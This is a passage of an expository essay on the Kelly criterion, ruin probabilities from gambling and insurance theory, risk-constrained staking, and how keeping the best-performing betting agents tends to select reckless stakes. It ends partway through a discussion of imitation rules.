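*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) makes it clearer what someone like Tom is betting on. It studies investors who choose a plan once and keep to it for a very long time. For investors with utility functions like Tom's and Harriet's, the best plan is the Kelly plan for odds that differ from the real ones. Tom's 50% is the Kelly stake for a coin that lands heads 55.6% of the time, and Harriet's 12.5% is roughly the Kelly stake for one that lands heads 47.2% of the time. With a fair coin, fewer than one in 4,000 runs of 1,000 tosses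 has at least 55.6% heads, but Tom's bankroll in those runs is so large that they dominate his expected utility. Eden and colleagues don't take a position on whether people ought to choose this way.

Kelly's defenders mostly accept Samuelson's mathematics. *Good and Bad Properties of the Kelly Criterion* (MacLean, Thorp and Ziemba, 2011) lists the rule's drawbacks as well as its advantages. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) calls the objections theoretically correct and says that no one had claimed the rule maximised every utility function.

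Ziemba also describes a simulation that shows how badly the rule can turn out. Bettors started with $1,000 and made 700 independent bets, each with an expected gain of 14% of the stake. Of 1,000 Kelly bettors, 166 finished with more than $100,000 and the median was $17,269, but the unluckiest ended with $18. Bettors who staked half as much had a median of $8,043 and a minimum of $145, and only one passed $100,000. About 13% of the Kelly bettors failed to make a profit, compared with under 5% of those who staked half as much.

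The remaining defence is practical. Ziemba quotes the economist Harry Markowitz, who argued that a cautious investor has no reason to exceed the Kelly stake, because doing so brings wider swings and no faster growth. This wouldn't persuade Tom, who isn't cautious and doesn't care about growth as such, but few owners of an agent are like him. An owner who wants the agent to still be in business after a few thousand bets can choose any stake from zero up to the Kelly fraction, depending on how much growth they will give up for a smoother run. Above the Kelly fraction, they would give up both growth and safety for a higher mean that very few runs reach.

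### When the agent has its edge wrong

All of this assumes the agent knows its chance of winning. An agent that overestimates its edge calculates too large a Kelly fraction and overbets even when it follows the rule correctly.

A standard approximation shows how much this costs. For small bets, ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2, so the growth rate is roughly

g(f) ≈ mf − s²f²/2,

where m is the edge and s² is the variance of the result per dollar staked. The best stake is m/s². An agent that stakes c times this amount gets c(2 − c) times the best growth rate.

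Betting half Kelly (c = 0.5) gives three quarters of the best growth rate. Betting one and a half times Kelly gives the same growth rate, but the swings are three times as large, and the chance of ever losing half the starting bankroll is about 79%, compared with 12.5% at half Kelly (the next section explains the calculation). At twice Kelly, growth is zero.

Since the best stake is proportional to the edge, an agent that thinks its edge is twice as large as it is will stake twice the Kelly fraction. Thorp compares several combinations of stake and error. Here 100% is the growth the agent expects from full Kelly:

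| True edge | Agent stakes half its estimated Kelly fraction | Agent stakes all of it | Agent stakes one and a half times it |
|---|---|---|---|
| half the estimate | 25% | 0 | −75% |
| equal to the estimate | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| one and a half times the estimate | 125% | 200% | 225% |

In fractional Kelly, the agent stakes a fixed part of its calculated Kelly fraction. The main argument for doing this is that it protects against overestimation while giving up fairly little growth. If the agent has overestimated its edge by a factor of two, half Kelly is exactly the right stake. If the estimate was correct, half Kelly gives up a quarter of the growth.

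Uncertainty alone is no reason to stake less if growth is all that matters. In the exact formula, g is linear in p, so an agent that considers 50% and 70% equally likely should stake as if its chance were 60%. But estimates tend to be too high. Thorp points out that people often find strategies by searching past data, which picks out flukes, and that strategies that work attract competitors until the edge shrinks. When Thorp tested a sports betting system in 1994, he used a model with deliberately low estimates. Starting with $50,000, the system made $123,000 in 101 days of betting, compared with the model's prediction of about $89,000.

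Errors in the edge also matter far more than errors in the variance. Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, put the relative importance of errors in means, variances and covariances at about 100 to 3 to 1 for investors who maximise expected log wealth, and about 20 to 2 to 1 for typical investors. A developer with limited time should therefore spend most of it checking the edge.

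Suppose an agent believes it wins 60% of its bets at even odds, but really wins 53%. It calculates a Kelly fraction of 20%, but the correct figure is 6%, and staking more than about 12% loses money in the long run.

| Stake fraction | How the agent arrives at it | Growth per round it expects | Actual growth per round | Median bankroll after 500 rounds, from $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | full Kelly, believing 60% | +2.0% | −0.8% | $1.62 |
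| 10% | half Kelly, believing 60% | +1.5% | +0.1% | $164 |
| 5% | quarter Kelly, believing 60% | +0.9% | +0.2% | $240 |
| 6% | full Kelly, knowing it is 53% | +0.2% | +0.2% | $246 |

An agent could easily come to believe this. About one in ten agents with a true 53% chance of winning each bet will win 60 or more of their first 100. Staking 20% still has an expected gain of 1.2% of the bankroll per round, so a developer who averages dollars across many such agents may see nothing wrong.

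This agent believes its edge is 20 cents per dollar staked, but its true edge is 6 cents. Even half the Kelly stake it calculates is therefore well above the true Kelly fraction, and leaves its growth barely positive. Choosing a safe fraction requires some idea of how far off the estimate might be.

Rare losses make the problem worse. For example, a bet that adds 1% to the stake 99.1% of the time and loses all of it the other 0.9% has a Kelly fraction of about 9%. After 100 rounds, about 40% of agents will not have seen a loss. If such an agent estimates its odds from its own record alone, it will put the chance of loss at zero. Under the Kelly formula, it will then stake its entire bankroll, and its first loss will leave it with nothing. Staking half the Kelly fraction doesn't help much, since the agent would still bet half its bankroll when the correct Kelly stake is about 9%.

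Ziemba describes an investment that Mohnish Pabrai made in a company's shares. Pabrai estimated that the investment had an 80% chance of at least doubling, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. The Kelly stake was 97.5% of Pabrai's wealth. Pabrai invested 10%, which Ziemba thinks was reasonable because Pabrai had other opportunities and might have misjudged the probabilities.

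### What results should change

Results are useful for staking because they can improve the estimate of the edge. If the estimate changes, the stake should change with it.

A card counter in blackjack raises the stake when the cards already dealt leave a favourable deck, and lowers it when they don't. Winning the last hand is not a reason to raise it. When the chance of winning changes from bet to bet, Thorp's rule at even odds is to stake pᵢ − qᵢ on bet i. The agent's earlier wins and losses affect the result of this formula only if they change its estimate of pᵢ.

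An agent that can't tell its good bets from its bad ones may have no reason to bet. Thorp considers a game in which half the hands have a 51% chance of winning and half have a 49% chance. The best stake on a good hand is 2% of the player's bankroll if the player can sit out the bad hands, but only 1.2% if the player has to stake a third as much on the bad ones. If the player has to stake the same amount on every hand, the best stake is zero.

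How far a run of wins should move the estimate depends on what the developer knew beforehand. A simple method is to treat that knowledge as a number of imaginary bets. Suppose the developer thinks large edges are rare and represents this belief as 400 imaginary bets with 200 wins. The agent then wins 60 of its first 100 real bets. The combined estimate is 260 wins in 500, or 52%, so the Kelly stake is 4%. A developer who used only the 100 real bets would stake 20%. If the true chance of winning is 53%, the 4% stake achieves nearly nine tenths of the best possible growth rate, while the 20% stake loses money over the long run.

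The choice of 400 is a judgement. If the agent's true chance of winning is 60%, the best stake is 20%, and staking 4% gives only about a third of the available growth. But the estimate improves with more evidence. After 1,000 more bets with 600 wins, it reaches 57.3% and the stake rises to 14.7%. A single extra win after the first 100 bets would have raised the stake only from 4% to about 4.2%.

The coin's odds are known, so a win should not change the fraction the agent stakes. The dollar amount still rises after heads, because a quarter of a larger bankroll is more money. But if the agent raises the fraction to 35% because it has been winning, and keeps doing this, it will fall further and further behind an agent that stays at 25%. This follows from Breiman's result, which covers rivals that adjust their stakes to past results. The same happens if the agent keeps raising the fraction after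 losses to win the money back.

An owner's goals can justify varying the fraction with the size of the bankroll. Samuelson notes that if there is a limit to how much utility money can bring, the best plan usually takes more risk than the Kelly bettor at low wealth and less at high wealth, which would mean staking a smaller fraction after a run of wins. A floor can justify staking a larger one. An agent that must keep at least $50 could stake a quarter of whatever it has above $50, which is $12.50 when it has $100 and $25 when it has $150. The second stake is a larger share of the total, but the owner chose the rule before any tosses and the wins haven't changed it. An agent has no reason to raise the fraction after wins unless it has a better estimate or a rule of this kind.

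A developer can keep the agent's probability estimates separate from its staking rule. Before each bet, the agent records its probability of winning and the payoffs, and a fixed formula turns them into a stake. The results are then used to update only the probability estimates. The owner chooses full, half or quarter Kelly based on how large a drawdown they can accept and how far they trust the estimates. If the developer instead feeds profits into a single prompt or reward that governs both the estimates and the staking, a lucky run can make the agent more confident about its edge and more willing to stake at any given edge, and the two increases multiply.

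## Calculating the chance of ruin

The owner's choice between full and half Kelly determines how likely the agent is to lose a large part of its bankroll. For simple bets, the owner can calculate this probability with a few lines of arithmetic. The calculation is easiest for an agent that stakes the same amount every round, whatever its bankroll.

### A fixed stake

Suppose an agent has 10 units, stakes one unit a round at even odds, and wins 55% of the time. The bet is favorable and the stake is modest, but the agent still has about a 13% chance of eventually going broke. If it stakes two units a round, the chance is about 37%.

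These figures come from the gambler's ruin formula. Let p be the chance of winning a bet, q = 1 − p the chance of losing it, and h the chance that the agent ever falls one unit below its current bankroll.

1. To go broke from n units, the agent has to fall by one unit n times. Each fall has the same chance, so the chance of ruin is hⁿ.
2. The agent can fall one unit by losing the next bet. If it wins that bet instead, it then has to fall two units. So h = q + ph².
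3. This equation has two solutions, h = 1 and h = q/p. An agent with an edge drifts upwards and has some chance of never falling below its starting point, so for this agent h = q/p. Without an edge, h = 1.

The chance of ruin for an agent with an edge is therefore (q/p)ⁿ. Here q/p is 0.818, so with ten stakes in the bank the chance of ruin is 0.818¹⁰, or 0.134. If the agent stakes two units at a time, the bank holds only five stakes, and the chance of ruin rises to 0.818⁵, or 0.367.

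| Bankroll, in stakes | 51% chance of winning | 53% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82% | 55% | 37% |
| 10 | 67% | 30% | 13% |
| 20 | 45% | 9% | 1.8% |
| 40 | 20% | 0.8% | 0.03% |

Much of the danger comes early. The agent with 10 units and a 55% chance has about a 9% chance of going broke within its first 100 bets, and about a 4% chance of going broke after that. If it doubles its bankroll, its chance of ruin from then on is 1.8%.

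That assumes the winnings stay in the account. If the owner withdraws everything above 10 units, the same agent is certain to go broke, because it will eventually lose ten bets in a row.

The formula also assumes that a win pays as much as a loss costs. Whelan (2025), in *The Gambler's Ruin with Asymmetric Payoffs*, varies the payoff while keeping the expected profit at 1% of the stake. The gambler starts with enough money for 100 bets and stops after tripling it. With even payoffs, the chance of ruin is 13%. It rises to 34% if a win pays twice the stake and to 64% if it pays 20 times the stake, because the bankroll swings more.

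For a gambler with an expected loss of 1% per stake, the effect is reversed. The chance of ruin is 98% with even payoffs and 71% with the 20-to-1 payoff. Expected losses add up over many small, even bets, while a long shot may reach the target first. A test that counts how many runs reach a target will therefore favour long shots among agents that have no edge.

### The insurer's version

Insurers have a more general form of the problem, because they collect steady premiums and pay claims of unpredictable size. Filip Lundberg introduced the standard model in his 1903 doctoral thesis, and Harald Cramér made it more rigorous in the 1930s (Lemvig, 2023, *Stochastic Processes in Non-Life Insurance (SkadeStok)*).

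In the Cramér-Lundberg model, an insurer starts with capital u and collects premiums at a constant rate c. Claims arrive at random moments, λ of them a year on average. Their sizes Y₁, Y₂ and so on are independent, with mean μ. After t years and N claims, the insurer's capital is

u + ct − (Y₁ + … + Y_N).

Ruin means that this falls below zero. If premiums don't exceed the average cost of claims (c ≤ λμ), ruin is certain in the long run. If they do, the chance of ruin depends on the adjustment coefficient R, the positive solution of

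λ(E[e^(RY)] − 1) = cR,

where E stands for the expected value. Lundberg's inequality says that the chance of ever being ruined is at most e^(−Ru).

The proof uses the quantity Z = e^(−R × capital), which is small when the insurer is rich and above 1 when its capital is negative. R is chosen so that the expected value of Z never changes from its starting value, e^(−Ru). Every ruined insurer has a Z above 1, so if more than a share e^(−Ru) of insurers were ruined, they alone would raise the average of Z above that starting value.

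*M8 Ruin Models* (Chen, 2026) includes an exercise about an insurer that expects 100 claims a year and charges 125 in premiums. The claims average 1 and follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of a large claim falls quickly with its size. Here R is 0.2. With a starting capital of 10, the upper bound on the chance of ruin is 13.5%, and the exact chance, from Chen's formula for exponential claims, is 10.8%. Each extra unit of capital multiplies the chance of ruin by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82.

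The same proof works for an agent that bets in rounds. If X is the agent's gain or loss in one round, R is the positive solution of

E[e^(−RX)] = 1.

For the gambler who wins or loses one unit, this becomes pe^(−R) + qe^R = 1, whose solution is e^(−R) = q/p. The bound e^(−Ru) is then (q/p)ᵘ, which is the gambler's ruin formula. The bound is exact here because the gambler hits zero without overshooting, so Z is 1 at ruin.

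An owner can use this equation for any fixed stake. The risk-averse agent described earlier stakes about $25 on the coin whatever its bankroll. It gains $12.50 or loses $10 on each flip, so R is about 0.02 per dollar. Its chance of ever losing everything is at most about 14% if it starts with $100 and 55% if it starts with $30.

These limits cover an unlimited future. As Chen notes, the chance of ruin over any fixed number of years is no higher, so the bound still holds for an owner with a deadline, though it may be too strict. Lemvig lists some ways the model is too simple: real claims vary with the season, some kinds become more frequent over time, and shareholders take dividends. An agent's bets can change in the same ways, and an owner who expects this should recalculate R under the worse conditions.

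### When one loss is enough

Lundberg's inequality needs E[e^(RY)] to be finite for some positive R. For some distributions it is infinite for every positive R, because the probability of a very large loss shrinks more slowly than the exponential grows. *The finite-time ruin probability of the nonhomogeneous Poisson risk model* (2017) defines heavy-tailed distributions by this property. Examples include the Pareto distribution and the lognormal, which insurers use to model car claims. For such losses, Lundberg's inequality gives no bound on the chance of ruin.

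The chance of ruin then follows a different rule, which one can derive by assuming that a single claim does all the damage. *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (2021) describes the idea. The insurer's capital grows at its normal rate, and after t years it is about u + (c − λμ)t. Then one claim larger than that arrives. Adding up the chance of such a claim over all future times gives

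chance of ruin ≈ λ/(c − λμ) × ∫ᵤ^∞ P(Y > y) dy.

This formula holds for large u and for the broad class of heavy-tailed distributions called subexponential. *A new class of large claim size distributions* (2013) cites the theorem behind it.

Suppose Chen's insurer faces Pareto claims instead, with P(Y > y) = 1/(1 + y)². The average claim is still 1 and premiums are still 125, but the chance of ruin is now roughly 4/(1 + u), or about 0.4% with capital of 1,000 average claims. With exponential claims, capital of about 26 average claims gives the same chance of ruin. Doubling a large capital only halves the chance of ruin from Pareto claims, but with exponential claims it roughly squares the chance, making a small probability much smaller.

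Heavy tails also change what happens before ruin. According to *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011), ruin ordinarily follows a build-up of small shocks, but with heavy tails a single large shock causes it.

When the agent with 10 units and a 55% chance of winning each bet goes broke, it lasts about 100 bets and wins only 45% of them, on average. (These figures come from reweighting each path by its chance of ending at zero, which swaps p and q.) Some runs end much sooner, but a developer would often have time to notice that the bankroll was falling and that the agent was winning less often than it should.

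Cutting the stake after that decline lowers the chance of ruin. Suppose the owner decides in advance to halve the stake for good if the bankroll ever falls to 5 units. The agent has a 37% chance of falling that far. If it does, it has ten of the smaller stakes left, so its chance of going broke from there is 13%. Its overall chance of going broke is the product of the two, about 5%, compared with 13% without the rule.

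The same rule does almost nothing if a single loss can take the bankroll from 10 units to below zero. The urn from the first section, where 999,999 balls pay $10 and one ball loses $5,499,990, is an extreme case. An agent that starts with $100,000 can't survive the bad ball until it has made about 540,000 draws, and it has a 42% chance of drawing the ball before then. Every draw before the bad ball pays $10, so the bankroll never falls in time for anyone to react.

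Strictly, this urn isn't heavy-tailed, because its largest loss is finite. R exists, but it's so small that the bound on the chance of ruin is about 98%. The bound is correct, but the owner can learn little from it except that the bankroll is far too small.

Ruin can also combine a slow decline with a sudden end. *On real growth and run-off companies in insurance ruin theory* (2015) studies insurers that invest their capital, and does not assume heavy-tailed claims. It suggests that bad investment returns first use up most of the money, and then a single claim takes the rest. In that case, an owner who watched the capital would get some warning.

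So a developer who waits for poor results before reducing an agent's risk is assuming that losses will be small compared with the bankroll, and can't confirm this from the agent's record. If R is estimated from past results and the large loss hasn't happened yet, the estimate will be too high. If the record contains no losses at all, the equation has no positive solution. The owner has to add the possible large losses to the list by hand, with their sizes and a guess at their probabilities.

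A limit on the size of a single loss makes that guess less important. Chen shows that if no claim can exceed M, then R is greater than (1/M) ln(c/λμ). The chance of ruin is therefore below (λμ/c)^(u/M). If an insurer's premiums are 25% above its average claims, capital of ten times the largest possible claim keeps the chance of ruin below 11%, whatever the distribution of claims below the limit.

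### Staking a share of the bankroll

An agent that stakes a fixed fraction of its bankroll never reaches exactly zero, as long as a single loss can't take everything it has. Ruin therefore has to be defined as falling below some floor, such as half the starting bankroll.

The insurer's argument still applies if one replaces capital with the logarithm of the bankroll, since each round adds something to that logarithm or subtracts something from it. In the standard approximation, where each bet moves the bankroll only slightly, R is twice the growth rate divided by the variance of the logarithm's change per round. For an agent that stakes c times the Kelly fraction, this works out at 2/c − 1. Thorp gives the resulting formula. The chance of ever falling to a share x of the starting bankroll is

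x^(2/c − 1).

At full Kelly the exponent is 1, so the chance is simply x. At half Kelly it is x³.

| Stake | Chance of ever falling to half | Chance of ever falling to a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| quarter Kelly | 0.8% | 0.001% |
| half Kelly | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| full Kelly | 50% | 20% |
| one and a half times Kelly | 79% | 58% |
| double Kelly | 100% | 100% |

Betting twice the Kelly fraction gives a growth rate of zero. The logarithm of the bankroll then follows a random walk with no drift, so given enough time it will reach any level, however low.

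Thorp also gives the chance that an agent doubles its bankroll before halving it, which is 2 in 3 at full Kelly and 8 in 9 at half Kelly. In his experience as a gambler and investor, most people strongly prefer half Kelly or something near it.

The table measures every fall from the starting bankroll, but owners often care about the drawdown, which is the fall from the highest point so far. Each new high is a new starting point, so an agent that keeps betting a fixed fraction will eventually lose half its peak bankroll, however small the fraction. Under the same approximation, a full Kelly agent has only a 10% chance of growing its bankroll tenfold without a 50% drawdown along the way, and a half Kelly agent has about a 37% chance. A rule that shuts an agent down after a 50% drawdown will therefore shut down many good agents if they run for long enough.

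Thorp's formula assumes that prices move without jumps and that the investor can keep adjusting the stake. Thorp points to the crash of October 1987, when American share prices fell by more than 20% in one day. An investor who had borrowed to hold $2 of shares for every $1 of their own money would have lost more than 40% of that money before they could sell. For shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Thorp calculates a Kelly stake of about 6.2 times the investor's own money. With that stake, a 20% fall would wipe out 124% of the investor's money, and the lender would bear whatever the investor couldn't pay.

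### Working back from a floor to a stake

The calculations so far start with a stake and produce a probability. An owner will usually want to start with limits on how much the agent may lose and how likely that loss may be, and then find the stake that gives the most growth within those limits.

Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, give a method for this. The owner chooses a floor α, as a share of the starting bankroll, and a tolerated probability β of ever falling below it. These combine into one number,

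λ = ln β / ln α.

(This λ has nothing to do with the insurer's claim rate.) Write M for the number that one round multiplies the bankroll by. The method maximises the growth rate E[ln M], subject to the constraint

E[M^(−λ)] ≤ 1.

The constraint works for the same reason as Lundberg's inequality. If it holds, the expected value of (bankroll)^(−λ) never rises. That value starts at 1, because the starting bankroll is counted as 1. When the bankroll is below the floor, (bankroll)^(−λ) is greater than α^(−λ), which equals 1/β. So the chance that the bankroll ever falls below the floor is less than β.

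For the coin, with a stake fraction f, the constraint is

½(1 + 0.5f)^(−λ) + ½(1 − 0.4f)^(−λ) ≤ 1.

Suppose the agent starts with $100, and the owner accepts a 5% chance that it ever falls below $50. Then λ = ln 0.05 / ln 0.5 = 4.32. The Kelly fraction of 25% breaks the constraint, so the owner lowers f until the left side equals 1, at about 9.4%. The agent therefore stakes about $9.40 on its first toss.

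| Tolerated chance of ever falling below $50 | λ | Largest stake fraction | Growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 25% | 0.62% |
| 12.5% | 3 | 12.5% | 0.47% |
| 5% | 4.3 | 9.4% | 0.38% |
| 1% | 6.6 | 6.5% | 0.28% |

The first two rows are full and half Kelly. Cutting the tolerated chance from 50% to 1% costs a little over half the growth.

The same λ also limits the chance of every other fall, because the chance of going below any share α is less than α^λ. The agent that stakes 9.4% has less than a 0.25% chance of ever falling below $25, and at most about a 21% chance of ever falling below $70. An owner who finds 21% too high can instead choose λ to limit the chance of falling below $70.

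For a bet with two outcomes, the method always gives either the Kelly stake or a fraction of it, so all it adds is a principled way to choose the fraction. It can do more when the agent has many bets to choose from. Busseti and colleagues tested it on 19 risky bets with 100 possible joint outcomes, a floor of 70% and a tolerated probability of 10%. They simulated 10,000 runs of 100 rounds:

| Method | Growth rate | Share of runs that fell below the floor |
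|---|---|---|
| full Kelly | 0.062 | 40% |
| constrained, λ = 6.46 | 0.043 | 7% |
| constrained, λ loosened to 5.5 | 0.047 | 10% |
| fractional Kelly, scaled to the same risk | about 0.035 | 10% |

Busseti and colleagues found that the bound was somewhat stricter than necessary, so they could loosen λ and still stay within 10%. The constrained method beat fractional Kelly in the first test because it also changed the mix of bets, while fractional Kelly only shrinks them all in proportion. In a second test, with returns drawn from a mixture of lognormal distributions, the two methods did about equally well. A developer whose agent holds a handful of similar bets may not gain much by using the constrained method instead of fractional Kelly.

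Unlike Thorp's formula, the constraint doesn't assume small, smooth moves. If the owner lists a crash among the possible outcomes, the constraint includes its full effect on M^(−λ) and rules out any stake at which the crash would take the whole bankroll. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) sets out the same constraint for bets with a finite list of outcomes, in a form that standard optimisation software can solve.

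The method needs the right probabilities, and fairly small errors matter. Suppose the coin lands heads only 47% of the time, but the owner believes it's fair and lets the agent stake 9.4%. The upper limit on the chance of ever falling below $50 is then about 37% instead of 5%, even though the bet still has a positive edge and the stake is below the true Kelly fraction of 11.5%. If the owner thinks heads could be as rare as 47%, they can run the calculation with that figure, which gives a stake of 4.3%. If the coin turns out to be fair, the agent's money will then grow at about 0.2% a round instead of 0.38%.

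## What is rewarded when the best-performing agents are kept or copied

An owner can calculate the stake from a floor and a tolerated chance of ruin without knowing which agents did best. Many developers instead run agents with different settings, keep or copy the ones with the best results, and drop the rest. With bets like the coin, this tends to select stakes far above the Kelly fraction, even if the developer records every failure.

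### A thousand agents, ten rounds

Suppose 1,000 agents start with $100 each. Half of them stake everything every round and half stake 25%, and each agent has its own coin. After ten rounds, an agent's bankroll depends only on its stake and its number of heads:

| Heads | Share of agents | Bankroll, staking everything | Bankroll, staking 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | $5,767 | $325 |
| 9 | 1.0% | $2,307 | $260 |
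| 8 | 4.4% | $923 | $208 |
| 7 | 11.7% | $369 | $166 |
| 6 | 20.5% | $148 | $133 |
| 5 | 24.6% | $59 | $106 |
| 4 | 20.5% | $24 | $85 |
| 3 or fewer | 17.2% | $9 or less | $68 or less |

Any all-in agent that got seven or more heads is ahead of every cautious agent, even one that got ten. About 86 of the 500 all-in agents will get at least seven heads. If the developer keeps the top 5%, or 50 agents, all 50 will almost certainly be all-in agents, even though the median all-in agent has $59 and the median cautious agent has $106.

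Counting the losers, the usual correction for survivorship bias, doesn't fix this, because the average over all agents also favours the reckless setting. The expected bankroll is $163 for the all-in agents and $113 for the cautious ones. Averaging the logarithm of the bankroll again reverses the order. Over ten rounds, it falls by an average of 0.53 for the all-in agents and rises by 0.06 for the cautious ones.

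Keeping more of the agents also helps. If the developer keeps the top half instead of the top 5%, about 62% of the agents kept are cautious, because the all-in agents are concentrated at the bottom of the ranking as well as the top. If the developer then copies each of these agents once, gives every agent a fresh $100 and repeats the exercise, the cautious share rises to about 72%.

This assumes that each agent bets on its own tosses. If the agents all bet on the same tosses, as copies of one model trading the same market might, every all-in agent ends up with the same bankroll. The all-in group then comes out ahead only if the coin lands heads at least six times, which happens 38% of the time. The developer is less likely to choose the reckless setting, but the choice depends on a single run of ten tosses, however many agents took part.

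### Longer windows and larger fields

The evaluation window is the number of rounds, n, over which a developer collects results before changing the agents. A longer window favours the cautious setting because the gap in growth widens in proportion to n, while the effect of luck grows only in proportion to √n.

To see how long the window has to be, compare an all-in agent and a cautious agent that are both z standard deviations luckier than typical. By the normal approximation, the logarithms of their bankrolls have changed by the same amount when

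−0.0527n + 0.458z√n = 0.0062n + 0.112z√n,

which gives n ≈ 35z². Someone who keeps only the very luckiest agents is selecting at a high z, and needs a much longer window:

| Agents kept, out of 1,000 | Rounds before the cautious are likely to take most of the places |
|---|---|
| best 20% | about 25 |
| best 5% | about 95 |
| best 1% | about 190 |
| single best | about 300 |

At one bet per trading day, 300 rounds take more than a year. Adding candidates makes the problem last longer. With 50 agents of each kind, the best performer is more likely to be an all-in agent through about round 170. With 5,000 of each kind, this continues through about round 450.

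If nobody intervenes, the cautious agents win easily. After 1,000 rounds, the median cautious agent has about $50,000, while the best of the 500 all-in agents probably has about a cent. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved more generally in 1992 that, among investors who save the same share of their wealth, Kelly bettors do best in the long run. These are investors who act as if they had logarithmic utility and correct beliefs.

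In a later paper, *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, Blume and Easley (2010) consider investors who maximise expected utility. Markets select those with correct beliefs if investors can trade claims on every possible outcome and discount the future equally, and if their total consumption stays within bounds. Selection can fail when some of these claims are missing or when total consumption grows too quickly.

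Even where the long-run result holds, it is of little help to a developer who selects every ten rounds. In the market, each bankroll can compound indefinitely. If the developer resets every agent to $100 after each selection, 1,000 rounds amount to 100 separate ten-round contests, and the all-in agents are favoured to finish at the top of each one.

### How contest size changes the winner

*On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) shows that whether rewarding only the winner encourages risk depends on the number of contestants. In the paper's main model, a very large population is randomly divided into groups of m. Each member plays the gamble it inherited, and the one with the highest outcome in each group leaves m copies while the others leave none.

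In an example with groups of two, one player always gets 1 and the other gambles. If the gamble yields 1.5 with probability 2/3 and otherwise nothing, the gambler wins two contests in three. If it yields 2.5 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 0.25, the safe player wins two in three. Both gambles average 1, so in small groups the advantage depends on how often the gamble beats the safe player's 1, and taking more risk isn't an advantage in itself.

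The coin gives a clear pattern. Start with equal numbers of all-in and cautious agents, let each play ten rounds, and copy the best of each group:

| Group size | Chance that the winner is all-in | Where repeated selection leads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | every agent cautious |
| 3 | 46% | every agent cautious |
| 4 | 51% | a lasting mix, about 60% all-in |
| 5 | 55% | every agent all-in |
| 16 | 81% | every agent all-in |
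| 64 | 99.7% | every agent all-in |

Dekel and Scotchmer prove that in large groups, selection favours the gamble with the better upper tail, a property they call tail dominance. One gamble tail-dominates another if it is more likely to exceed some level and at least as likely to exceed every higher level, regardless of how the two compare below it. An all-in agent can finish with $5,767, while a cautious one can finish with at most $325, so selection in a large enough group favours the all-in agents even though the median one has lost 41% of its money.

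They also consider a single contest in which the whole population competes and one winner supplies the entire next generation. One gamble pays 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the other pays 0 or 2. The first is better, but in a large population many players get 2 and a tie-break determines the winner, so the worse gamble wins almost as often. If the 0 stands for ruin, a leaderboard that rewards only first place does almost nothing to remove the agents that can be ruined.

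In that model, the riskier gamble is guaranteed to take over only under a stronger condition: it must be able to produce outcomes that the other gamble can't. The all-in coin meets this condition, but many real pairs of strategies won't, so Dekel and Scotchmer's results don't mean that gamblers will fill every leaderboard.

### When an outstanding result is a bad sign

After ten rounds, an agent with $166 must be a cautious one that got seven heads, and an agent with $369 must have staked everything. A developer who wants the setting with the higher growth rate should therefore prefer the agent with less money.

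Research on luck in organisations finds similar reversals. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) compares several models of how success relates to merit. In a 1991 model by James March, winning against intense competition requires excessive risk, so outstanding success indicates risk-taking more than good strategy. In a 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, the most successful can be less able than the next most successful, even without competition. Exceptional results tend to come from situations where early success makes later success much more likely, and in those situations early luck can outweigh ability.

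Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, model selection without risk-taking. They simulate 50 firms, each with a skill of either 1 or 0. A firm's performance is its skill plus a luck term, which it draws once and keeps for life. In every period, new firms replace the worst-performing 10%, and each new firm has a 50% chance of having a skill of 1.

If luck is normally distributed, the share of surviving firms that are skilled keeps rising. If luck follows a long-tailed distribution (Student's t with one degree of freedom), the share rises at first, then falls back towards 50%, so firms that have survived 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20.

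This happens because the bar for survival keeps rising as weak firms leave. One can work out the effect for a single bar, starting with equal numbers of skilled and unskilled firms:

| Performance needed to survive | Skilled share of survivors, normal luck | Skilled share, long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| above 1 | 76% | 67% |
| above 3 | 94% | 59% |
| above 10 | 99.99% | 53% |

The extra point of skill makes a result above 10 far more likely if luck is normally distributed, but hardly changes the odds if luck is long-tailed. In the long-tailed case, a firm with such a result has had enormous luck with or without the extra point.

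The reversal disappears if firms draw new luck every period, even from the long-tailed distribution, because a firm then survives by passing several separate tests, none of which requires an extreme result. The reversal can return if performance follows a random walk, where each period's luck adds to the total so far, and selection removes enough firms each time. A bankroll that carries over between evaluations is closer to a random walk. An agent that won its first six tosses may stay near the top for a long time, even if it does nothing well afterward.

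For the coin, a developer could give each agent a fresh $100 every ten rounds and drop those that finish below $85. About 83% of cautious agents pass each time, compared with 38% of all-in agents. After three windows, 57% of the cautious agents and 5% of the all-in agents remain, so about nine survivors in ten are cautious. Restarting the bankrolls works here because the bar is modest. With the same restarts and a bar of $350, only all-in agents could pass. (A low bar does nothing against an agent whose large loss is too rare to have shown up.)

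### Which imitation rules favour luck

Agents can also copy each other directly, without a developer ranking them. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, Schlag (1996) studies people who repeatedly choose among actions with uncertain payoffs. After each round, each person sees one other person's action and its payoff, remembers nothing else, and decides whether to switch actions.

The natural rule is to copy anyone who did better. Schlag shows that this rule can lower the average payoff, because it treats a lucky payoff the same as a certain one. Suppose one action always pays $90, while another pays $100 with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing, which averages $80. When a safe player meets a gambler, the gambler has done better 80% of the time, and the safe player switches. The gambler switches only in the other 20% of cases. In a large population that follows this rule, nearly everyone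 ends up gambling.

Schlag's alternative is proportional imitation. A person never copies someone who did worse, and copies someone who did better with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. If payoffs range from $0 to $100, a $10 advantage leads to copying 10% of the time and a $90 advantage 90% of the time. When a safe player and a gambler observe each other:

- the safe player switches with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08;
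- the gambler switches with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

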